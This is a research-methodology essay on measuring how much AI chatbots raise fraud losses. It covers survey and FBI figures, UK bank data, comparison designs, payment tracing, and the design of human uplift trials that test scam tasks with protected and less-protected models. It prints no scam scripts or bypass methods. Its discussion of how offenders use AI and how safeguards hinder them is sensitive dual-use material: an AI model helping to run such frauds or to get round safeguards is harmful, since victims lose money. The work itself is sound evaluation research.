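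A survey can easily include too many or too few people with large losses. Gallup interviewed 5,173 adults, so each one represents about 49,000 Americans, and a single respondent who lost $100,000 adds almost $5 billion to the national total. Chance alone could therefore change the result by many billions of dollars.

Javelin's total is almost certainly too low. In 2025, people who complained to the FBI about investment fraud, romance scams, fake technical support and government impersonation reported losses of $12.5 billion. Subtracting all the losses that people outside the United States reported, for any crime, still leaves about $10.9 billion. That is more than Javelin's estimate for all scams, and most victims never complain to the FBI.

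The 45% fall is also hard to interpret. Sando (2026), in *2026 Identity Fraud Study*, attributes it partly to greater awareness and industry task forces, but also to clearer definitions of a scam. Javelin revises its questions for scam victims each year, so the fall may partly reflect a change in what people counted as a scam. Javelin adds that scammers increasingly steal information to use in later frauds. Criminals opened new accounts in the names of 31% more people, and Javelin counts those losses separately from scams.

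Differences in reporting explain much of the gap between the surveys and the official totals. In Gallup's survey, victims reported 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. The rate was 3% for losses under $125 and 20% for losses of $2,000 or more. Because large losses make up most of the money, 20% is the better rate for scaling up the FTC's dollar total. Dividing that total, $15.9 billion, by 0.20 gives about $80 billion, which is reasonably close to Gallup's $68 billion, while using the overall rate of 13% gives $122 billion.

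Other estimates are higher. The FTC says the true cost in 2024 could have been as much as $195.9 billion, and cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or Better Business Bureau. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) gives $99 billion for "digital fraud" in 2025, with 16% of consumers affected. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, has recommended a common definition of scams and a government-wide estimate, but the FBI disagreed with both.

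Scaling up total losses does not correct the share that involves AI. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) estimates total losses of $148 billion and AI-enabled losses of $6.3 billion. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the AI share remains 4.3%. Scaling both equally implicitly assumes that victims who mention AI are as likely to complain as other victims, and that the FBI's AI label is accurate. When Gallup asked victims directly, 12% said the scam had included AI or a deepfake, more than five times the share of FBI complaints with the AI label.

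### What British surveys and banks recorded

The Crime Survey for England and Wales covers crime experienced by a sample of households, whether or not they told the police. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses it to estimate that there were 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, 11% more than a year earlier. Most of the rise came from bank and credit account fraud, which offenders can often commit without talking to the victim.

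The survey counts frauds rather than the money lost, and it leaves out frauds against businesses. It also includes many cases in which the victim lost nothing in the end. The ONS estimates that 3 million of the 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025 involved a loss, and that victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of those. An estimate of what offenders take should use the loss before any refund.

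Bank records show a smaller rise in the amount stolen. Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* (2026). Payment Expert (2026) reports that cases rose by 11%. Losses from authorised fraud, where the victim makes the payment, rose by 19% to £576.4 million, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5%.

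City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) reports that the banks' trade association blames AI for a "lower barrier for entry". But authorised fraud rose by 29% in 2019, long before ChatGPT. A lower barrier should also bring in new scammers and therefore more cases, yet in the first half of 2025 cases of authorised fraud fell by 8% while losses rose by 12%, according to Credit Connect's *£629.3m stolen by fraudsters in 2025* (2025). The average loss per case therefore rose by about 22%, which looks more like scammers choosing richer victims or more lucrative scams than many beginners joining in.

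The refund rules of October 2024 also changed the baseline. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) reports that banks refunded 88% of the losses covered by the rules in the first year. An independent evaluation found that Britain's policies on authorised fraud had reduced losses, and Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) puts the fall at £73 million. If all of that fall occurred in 2025, losses without the policies would have been about £649 million, 34% higher than in 2024 instead of the recorded 19%. A simple before-and-after comparison would then miss almost half of the growth that AI or anything else might have caused.

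### Comparing frauds with more and less conversation

A better design, called difference-in-differences, compares recorded fraud in two groups that AI should affect differently. If fraud would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, the difference in growth measures AI's effect.

An obvious way to divide frauds is by how much conversation they require, since chatbots save scammers the most work where they have to talk the most. The table divides the FBI's figures this way. The group that requires more conversation contains investment and romance fraud. The other contains card and cheque fraud, identity theft, and sales in which someone fails to pay or deliver.

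| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints, more conversation | 57,393 | 65,829 | 96,143 |
| Complaints, less conversation | 84,019 | 83,851 | 106,927 |
| Losses, more conversation | $5.22 billion | $7.24 billion | $9.58 billion |
| Losses, less conversation | $0.61 billion | $1.16 billion | $0.97 billion |

In 2025, complaints rose by 46% in the first group and 28% in the second. Dividing 1.46 by 1.28 suggests that AI increased complaints in the first group by about 15%. The same calculation for 2024 also gives 15%.

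The result is completely different when measured by losses: AI appears to have reduced conversational fraud by 27% in 2024 and increased it by 58% in 2025. This is mainly because losses from failed payments and deliveries rose from $310 million to $785 million in 2024, then fell to $503 million in 2025. A few large cases could produce a swing like that.

Even the steady 15% may have nothing to do with AI. Authorised fraud in Britain outgrew unauthorised fraud by about 32% in 2019 and by only 25% in 2025, so conversational fraud can grow faster without chatbots. Better card security can push offenders from unauthorised to authorised fraud, which would widen the gap even if total fraud stayed the same. AI can also help someone build a fake shop, which would narrow the gap. Losses from business email compromise, which depends heavily on persuasion, were only 3% higher in 2025 than in 2023.

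Changes in how people report fraud or how agencies classify it can also ruin the comparison. Between 2023 and 2025, phishing complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 or over rose from 2,856 to 48,064, while phishing complaints from everyone fell by more than a third. Phishers are very unlikely to have changed their targets that much in two years. A credible study would need stable categories, several years of data from before chatbots, and evidence that the two groups grew at similar rates during those years.

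### Comparing languages and countries

Chatbots removed a bigger obstacle for scammers targeting Finland than for those targeting the United States, because few people outside Finland write good Finnish. Suppose losses rise by 60% among Finnish speakers and 20% among English speakers. Dividing 1.6 by 1.2 suggests that AI increased losses among Finnish speakers by a third.

This figure is correct only if AI had no effect on fraud in English. If AI increased English-language losses by 10%, the true increase in Finnish is about 47%. The comparison measures how much more AI increased fraud in Finnish than in English, so it usually understates the full effect.

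Displacement causes the opposite error, an overestimate. Suppose English speakers and Finnish speakers would each have lost $120 million without AI, but chatbots lead scammers to shift $10 million of those losses from English speakers to Finnish speakers. Losses are then $110 million and $130 million, and comparing the two groups gives an 18% uplift, although total losses have not changed. Researchers should therefore check whether the two groups' combined losses rose.

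Countries also differ in their banks, refund rules and police. Comparing language communities within one country would avoid most of these differences. For example, if complaint forms recorded the language of the scam, a study could compare Chinese-language and English-language scams targeting people living in the United States. The study would still have to account for translation software, which had already lowered the language barrier before chatbots.

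### Using release dates and blocks

A natural experiment occurs when an outside event cuts off a model for some offenders but not others. Italy's four-week loss of access to ChatGPT in spring 2023 seems to be one, but its effect on recorded fraud could be too small to detect. The block affected scammers in Italy, while many of the people who defraud Italians live elsewhere. If offenders in Italy commit 5% of the fraud against Italians and ChatGPT had raised their takings by 25%, losing it would reduce Italians' losses by only 1%. That drop would be indistinguishable from ordinary monthly variation, and the actual drop would be even smaller because some scammers would get around the block or use another model.

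A worldwide release affects far more offenders, but it leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Offenders also take time to adopt a new model, and developers may have released several more by then. The best release to study would be of a model that can do something no other model can, such as speak convincingly in a language other developers have neglected, and its timing would be unrelated to trends in fraud.

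Victims may also file complaints long after a fraud begins. In 2025, the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. A fraud that began before a model's release could therefore first appear in the records many months after the release. Researchers should date each fraud by the scammer's first message, which victims can often find on their phones.

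### Tracing payments

Payment data can reveal losses that victims never report. Complaints mentioning cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the FBI's total for 2025, and many cryptocurrencies have a public record of every transfer. An investigator who traces one victim's payment to a digital wallet can see how much other people sent there and when.

Two complaints that look unrelated may come from one operation, and a shared bank account can also reveal the link. In March 2025, a Missouri home buyer sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after receiving false instructions by email. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The account's owner was also a victim, whom scammers had told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong.

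With enough links like these, researchers could tell whether new groups are entering or existing ones are growing, which they can't do from complaint totals. If total takings double while the number of operations stays the same, existing scammers are doing more. If the number of operations doubles and each takes as much as before, newcomers probably account for the growth.

Checking the estimate against recorded fraud mainly requires that investigators find the same share of scam wallets and accounts before and after offenders adopt AI. If their software improves, they will find more wallets and mistake better detection for more fraud. A group that starts using twice as many wallets could also look like two groups. Researchers also can't tell from payment records who used a chatbot, so they would have to match the records with other evidence, such as accounts that AI companies have banned.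 Matching against banned accounts would miss offenders who run their own models.

Data on stopped payments also have a selection problem. The FBI's team for recovering stolen money froze 58% of the $1.16 billion it tried to freeze in 2025. That percentage is far too high to use for b, the chance that a payment is stopped, because the team handled only 3,900 incidents, a tiny fraction of all complaints, and a freeze works best when the victim notices the fraud quickly.

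### When the records and the estimate disagree

Recorded growth has three parts:

$$\text{recorded growth} = U \times G \times R$$

U is the uplift ratio, G is how much losses would have grown without AI, and R is the change in the share of losses that victims report. Romance scam losses reported to the FBI rose from $653 million in 2023 to $929 million in 2025, a ratio of 1.42. The next table shows what G must have been for different values of U from the worked estimate, if reporting did not change and AI had little effect before 2024.

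| Uplift ratio | What losses would have done without AI |
|---|---|
| 0.66 | More than doubled |
| 1.34 | Risen by 6% |
| 3.0 | Fallen by 53% |
| 5.0 | Fallen by 72% |

The two highest values are very hard to believe, because few kinds of fraud were shrinking. Romance scams would have had to shrink by 69% without AI to fit the value of 5.0, even if chatbots had already raised losses by 10% in 2023. The lowest value is also doubtful, but less so, since some other frauds roughly doubled.

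Comparing romance scams with another type of fraud can narrow the range. Losses from card and cheque fraud, which needs little conversation, rose by 63% over the same period. If romance scam losses would have grown as fast without AI, U is 1.42/1.63, or 0.87. If they would not have grown at all, U is 1.42. The geometric mean of these two values is about 1.11, lower than the central estimate of 1.34. An analyst who trusted 1.11 and 1.34 equally could settle on about 1.22. An increase in reporting would lower the figure further.

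At the central estimate, AI caused about a quarter of current romance-scam losses, or about $237 million of the FBI's 2025 total. Complaints labeled as involving AI account for only $19 million, but this is weak evidence against the estimate because the label depends on victims noticing the AI. Javelin's finding that romance scams fell by 41% in 2025 deserves more weight because it conflicts with a 38% rise in losses in the FBI's complaints. But Javelin's questions have changed, which makes its trend less reliable, so the conflict is a reason to widen the range rather than average the two figures.

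If the estimate needs adjusting, details in the records can suggest which factor to change. Romance complaints rose by 30% from 2023 to 2025, while the average loss rose by only about 10%, from $36,600 to $40,100. Most of the growth in losses therefore came from more victims, which supports holding the average payment roughly constant. If payment tracing showed no increase in the number of operations, the entry factor should fall from 1.25 to about 1, reducing the central estimate from 1.34 to 1.07.

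A low result for 2025 could also mean that offenders had barely begun to automate. Gressel and colleagues heard of no operation that had fully automated building trust, whereas the worked estimate assumes that half of scammers let a chatbot handle most of the conversation. If adoption was low, the analyst should lower the share of adopters for 2025 but keep the estimated effect of adoption. Lowering that effect instead would make the forecast for later years too low.

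## Designing an uplift study that supplies the missing numbers

Recorded losses can rule out extreme estimates, but they can't show what a chatbot changes for the person using it. An experiment can measure some of those changes, but the other inputs to the estimate have to come from different sources.

| Input | Most promising source |
|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt (c) | Experiment |
| Chance that the victim agrees to pay (s) | Experiment with consenting targets |
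| Attempts per offender (a) | Time saved in an experiment, plus records of how offenders spend their hours |
| Chance that the payment is stopped (b) and sum sent (L) | Bank records |
| Number of offenders (n) | Payment tracing and forums |
| Share the offender keeps (r) | Criminal-market prices |
| Risk of being caught, as offenders see it (d) | Offender interviews |

### How a human uplift study works

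A human uplift study gives AI to a randomly chosen group of people and compares their performance on a task with that of a group without it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. Half of those studies had 110 participants or fewer. Several of the problems they describe would affect a study of fraud.

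The AI can change during the study. One expert noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks with or without AI. Participants in the AI group gained access to two new models in the last three weeks. If everyone in the AI group gets an update on the same day, the comparison is still fair, but the result is an average over several models. Developers can prevent mid-study changes by supplying a fixed version. That version will probably be out of date by publication, so researchers should keep the tasks ready to run again.

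People also differ in how well they use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, notes that participants may use AI less than researchers expect, or too much. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Scammers who work with ChatGPT every day are probably more proficient than these participants. A fraud study should test participants' AI skills beforehand and spread each skill level evenly across the groups.

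Keeping AI away from the comparison group is difficult. Hong and colleagues blocked it on the study's devices and network, and only four of the 76 people in that group admitted to occasional use. When METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, paid software developers to do some of their tasks without AI, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do that way. The experiment therefore missed the tasks where AI probably helped most. A fraud study can avoid this by setting the tasks itself. It should also include dropouts in their original group's results, because a high dropout rate could otherwise make one group look better than it was.

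Most experiments are much shorter than a romance scam. Researchers could study the later stages of a scam by asking participants to take over an invented conversation in its tenth week. A result for one type of fraud would still be weak evidence about other types.

### Groups, participants and targets

A study of fraud could compare three groups:

- The ordinary-tools group has web search and translation software, but no chatbot or AI search summaries.
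- The protected-model group has the same tools and a commercial model with its usual safeguards.
- The less-protected group has the same tools and a version of that model with fewer safeguards, on monitored computers that can contact only the study's targets.

Comparing the ordinary-tools group with the protected-model group gives the uplift from the product as sold. Comparing the two AI groups shows how much the safeguards hinder an offender, which could be substantial. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) set hacking challenges for 157 people. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-ups. The less-protected group could produce material that works in a real fraud, so it should go ahead only if an independent board agrees that the answer justifies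 the risk. A developer assessing a new model should add a group that uses an older one, since many scammers already use older models.

Active scammers won't volunteer, so researchers need stand-ins. They could recruit complete beginners, people with technical skills, and people who persuade others for a living, such as fundraisers. Bonuses for success would give participants some of a scammer's motivation, but would also tempt the ordinary-tools group to cheat. On the easiest challenge that Aguirre and colleagues set, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants, though most of their results were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing for the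 effect itself.

The targets should consent and lose no money, but people who expect a scam are harder to fool. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, contacted 644 members of a long-running health study while posing as an invented government agency, without asking for further consent. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* describes a compromise in which participants agreed to join a study of how well they "understand themselves and others", but did not know that it included simulated phishing emails.

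A better compromise might be to recruit people for several months of research on online communication and tell them that some messages could be misleading. Each person could receive $20 in a study account. Sending that money to a stranger is much closer to a real payment than clicking a link is, though still very different from sending one's savings. The researchers could refund the money afterwards.

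### What to measure

In rough order of value to the estimate, the study should record:

1. the cost per success, which is total spending on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number that succeed
2. the time participants spend on each stage
3. the share who complete the whole fraud, from preparation to a simulated payment
4. the share of attempts that get past working filters and bank checks
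5. the lowest skill level at which people succeed

Researchers need to record how long every participant spends, including those who give up. Novices who completed one of Aguirre and colleagues' challenges did so 2.2 times as fast with AI. That comparison can mislead if AI also changes who finishes, for example by helping slower people finish.

An offender earns nothing from half a fraud, so completion matters, but it can be too rare to measure well. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the other group completed the core sequence of tasks, yet the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at several points and observing how people use the AI, which would help to explain such a result.

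Filters and bank checks need separate tests. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam conversations through three content filters, which flagged none of them, because friendly messages look harmless. A bank might still stop the victim's payment. Researchers could test this by running simulated payments through a copy of a bank's fraud-detection system, with the bank's help.

Researchers should define success before they start. Yu and colleagues report that 16.4% of their targets "converted", a category that includes people who answered without scepticism but gave no information. About 12% gave personal information, and almost 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Among the 203 people who answered a call or phoned in, the conversion rate was 52%. An analyst could therefore take a value for s anywhere from 5% to 52% from the same experiment.

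### Why cost per success is more useful than a success rate

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues for measuring cost per success in tests of hacking. A model completed one challenge in 1.7% of attempts, at $3.81 per attempt, and another in 4.16%, at $40.18 per attempt. The average cost of a success was $224 for the first challenge and $965 for the second, although the second had the higher success rate. Irregular argues that many criminals can afford $224, so a 1.7% success rate is less reassuring than it sounds.

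For fraud, a success should mean a payment that gets through:

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{c}{s(1-b)}$$

In the romance-scam example, the cost per success is $50/(0.02 × 0.75), or about $3,333. The expected penalty adds $667, and the scammer keeps $5,000 of each payment, so the profit per success is $1,000. If a chatbot cuts the work from three hours to one, the cost per success falls to $1,333 and the profit triples to $3,000. A study that reported only success rates would find no uplift, because the chatbot is no more persuasive than the scammer.

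Irregular's figures cover only the cost of running the model, so a fraud study would have to add the cost of human labour. It should also report the minutes people worked and the amount of text the model processed, because wages differ and AI prices fall quickly.

The measure works best when failures have few consequences. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which uses a similar formula, assumes that attempts are independent. This assumption is reasonable for a scammer who writes to thousands of strangers, but much less so for one who targets a single company, whose staff may become suspicious after one clumsy email.

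If every attempt fails, the results set no upper limit on the cost per success, but the money spent gives a rough lower limit. Suppose 300 attempts cost $10,000 and all fail. The true success rate is probably below 1%, so a success probably costs more than $3,300. Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before stopping, because a failure after spending $10,000 is much more informative than one after spending $2.

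### How many targets the study needs

Suppose 12% of targets send the money when participants use ordinary tools, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 18% with AI. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of targets in each group is then

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

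where p₁ is 0.12, p₂ is 0.18 and p̄ is their average, 0.15. The answer is about 555 per group, or 1,665 for three groups. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims about AI, which raises the number to about 940 per group.

Even that may be too few, because each participant would contact many targets. A talented participant does well with most of them, so 20 targets of the same participant provide less information than 20 targets of different participants. If the correlation between outcomes for the same participant's targets is 0.05, the number of targets needed rises from the original 555 to about 1,080, contacted by about 55 participants.

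A study that overestimates its baseline may be too small to detect the effect. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the group without AI to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. They calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the fraud study, if the baseline were 4% instead of 12%, detecting a 50% increase, to 6%, would take about 1,860 targets per group. A pilot study would help avoid this mistake.

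The central estimate assumes that AI raises the average success rate by only 10%, from 12% to 13.2% in this example. Detecting that increase would take about 12,000 targets per group. Time savings are far easier to detect. If two-thirds of people take between half and twice the typical time, fewer than 20 participants per group are enough to detect that AI halves the typical time.

### What no laboratory can supply

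Researchers decide who commits the simulated fraud, so the experiment can show how many people become able to commit fraud but not how many would choose to. Forums offer some evidence on how many people take up fraud. *All the Pieces Matter!* covers 50,761 accounts on Dread, of which 71.6% posted about only one stage of fraud. Researchers could follow new accounts that ask for beginners' advice and count how many later discuss banks or laundering. This would be a weak measure, because one person can have several accounts and many people talk about fraud without committing it. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a summary of research on 100 million forum posts, reports that most offenders struggle to adopt AI.

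A laboratory also cannot reproduce the fear of arrest. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, read 163 forum conversations from early 2025 and found offenders worrying about whether AI worked and whether using it would expose them. Interviewers could estimate d by asking how many of 100 people doing the same work would be arrested within a year. They would need to ask people who decide how much fraud to attempt. Of the 145 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed, 115 were low-level workers, who know how long the work takes but do not make that decision.

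Prices are probably the best evidence on cash-out. *All the Pieces Matter!* finds that discussion of AI is common in the communities that share knowledge but rare in those concerned with banks and laundering. This is consistent with AI doing little for cash-out, though launderers may talk elsewhere. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that profiles set up with other people's identity documents cost $70 to $100, and that a copy of a fake trading website cost a little over $200. Tracking these prices and the price of mule accounts over time would show what becomes scarcer as scammers adopt AI. Prices from completed sales, found in seized or leaked records, would be better evidence than advertised prices.

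AI companies' logs could show how many attempts an offender makes before a ban and how much of the offender's time refusals waste. Banks could supply the size of payments, the share they stop and how long a mule account lasts. Companies often introduce changes in stages, which Paskov and colleagues describe as an underused chance to measure effects. If a company randomly chose which suspicious accounts got a new safeguard first, it could measure how much the safeguard reduced misuse on its own service. It would need other companies' data to tell how many offenders had switched to another service.

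### Protecting people and publishing safely

The people who play scammers could learn to commit fraud. As a precaution, the researchers could give each stage to a different person, so that nobody practises the whole fraud, and measure whether each team completes it.

Targets may feel humiliated or frightened. Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for severe distress, reviewed the conversations twice a day and had rules for stopping them. Afterwards, they told participants about the AI and let them delete their data. Yu and colleagues also planned to debrief their targets, but the pandemic interrupted the debriefings, which were still unfinished when they published almost two years later. Their targets were 86 years old on average, and 82 of them had dementia. Researchers should not begin a study that deceives people until they have a reliable way to debrief them promptly.

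The published report should include costs, times and success rates but leave out the most effective messages and any method of bypassing safeguards. Researchers can share that material privately with banks, developers and approved reviewers. Hong and colleagues' advisory board considered the risks of publication and authorised it. The report should still describe the basic facts of the study. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that reports on new models often leave unclear whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

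| Item | Minimum to report |
|---|---|
| Model | Version, dates, safeguards and any changes during the study |
| Comparison | Tools allowed, and how many people used AI against the rules |
| Participants | Skill, AI experience, training, pay and dropouts in each group |
| Targets | What they knew, and how many the participants contacted, reached and persuaded |
| Success | The definition chosen in advance |
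| Cost | Minutes by stage and computing costs, including failed attempts |
| Results | The size and uncertainty of every effect, including null results |
| Harm and funding | Any distress, and any money or free access from AI companies |

### Choosing the next study

The best next study would narrow the estimate most for its cost. In the worked estimate, the high case was about 7.6 times the low one, and entry accounted for the largest share of that spread (34%). But even a very uncertain input is a poor choice to study if no affordable study would reveal much about it.

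The table multiplies each input's share of the spread by the fraction of its range that a study might remove. That fraction is a guess for every study except the persuasion trial.

| Study | Input | Share of spread | Part of range removed | High case ÷ low case afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed tasks, plus staff records from scam operations | Attempts per offender | 28% | 50% | 5.7 |
| Payment tracing to count operations | Entry | 34% | 30% | 6.2 |
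| Bank records | Payments not stopped | 14% | 60% | 6.4 |
| Persuasion trial with 555 targets per group | Success per attempt | 13% | 10% | 7.4 |

The persuasion trial would add little to the estimate, which already assumes that AI improves a scammer's success rate by between 0% and 30%. With 555 targets per group, the trial would measure the ratio of the two success rates only to within a factor of about 1.36 in either direction, which is wider than that whole range. The trial would be more informative for someone who thinks AI could triple a scammer's success.

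Costs can change the order. If payment tracing cost $1 million and the bank study $200,000, the bank study would narrow the estimate more per dollar. A developer choosing safeguards also needs to know how many offenders would switch to another model, which none of these four studies measures.

The ranking should also account for which step limits the fraud, and Aguirre and colleagues likewise recommend concentrating on bottlenecks. If prices showed that the supply of mule accounts was limiting romance scams, the money for a persuasion trial would be better spent on measuring how quickly banks close those accounts.
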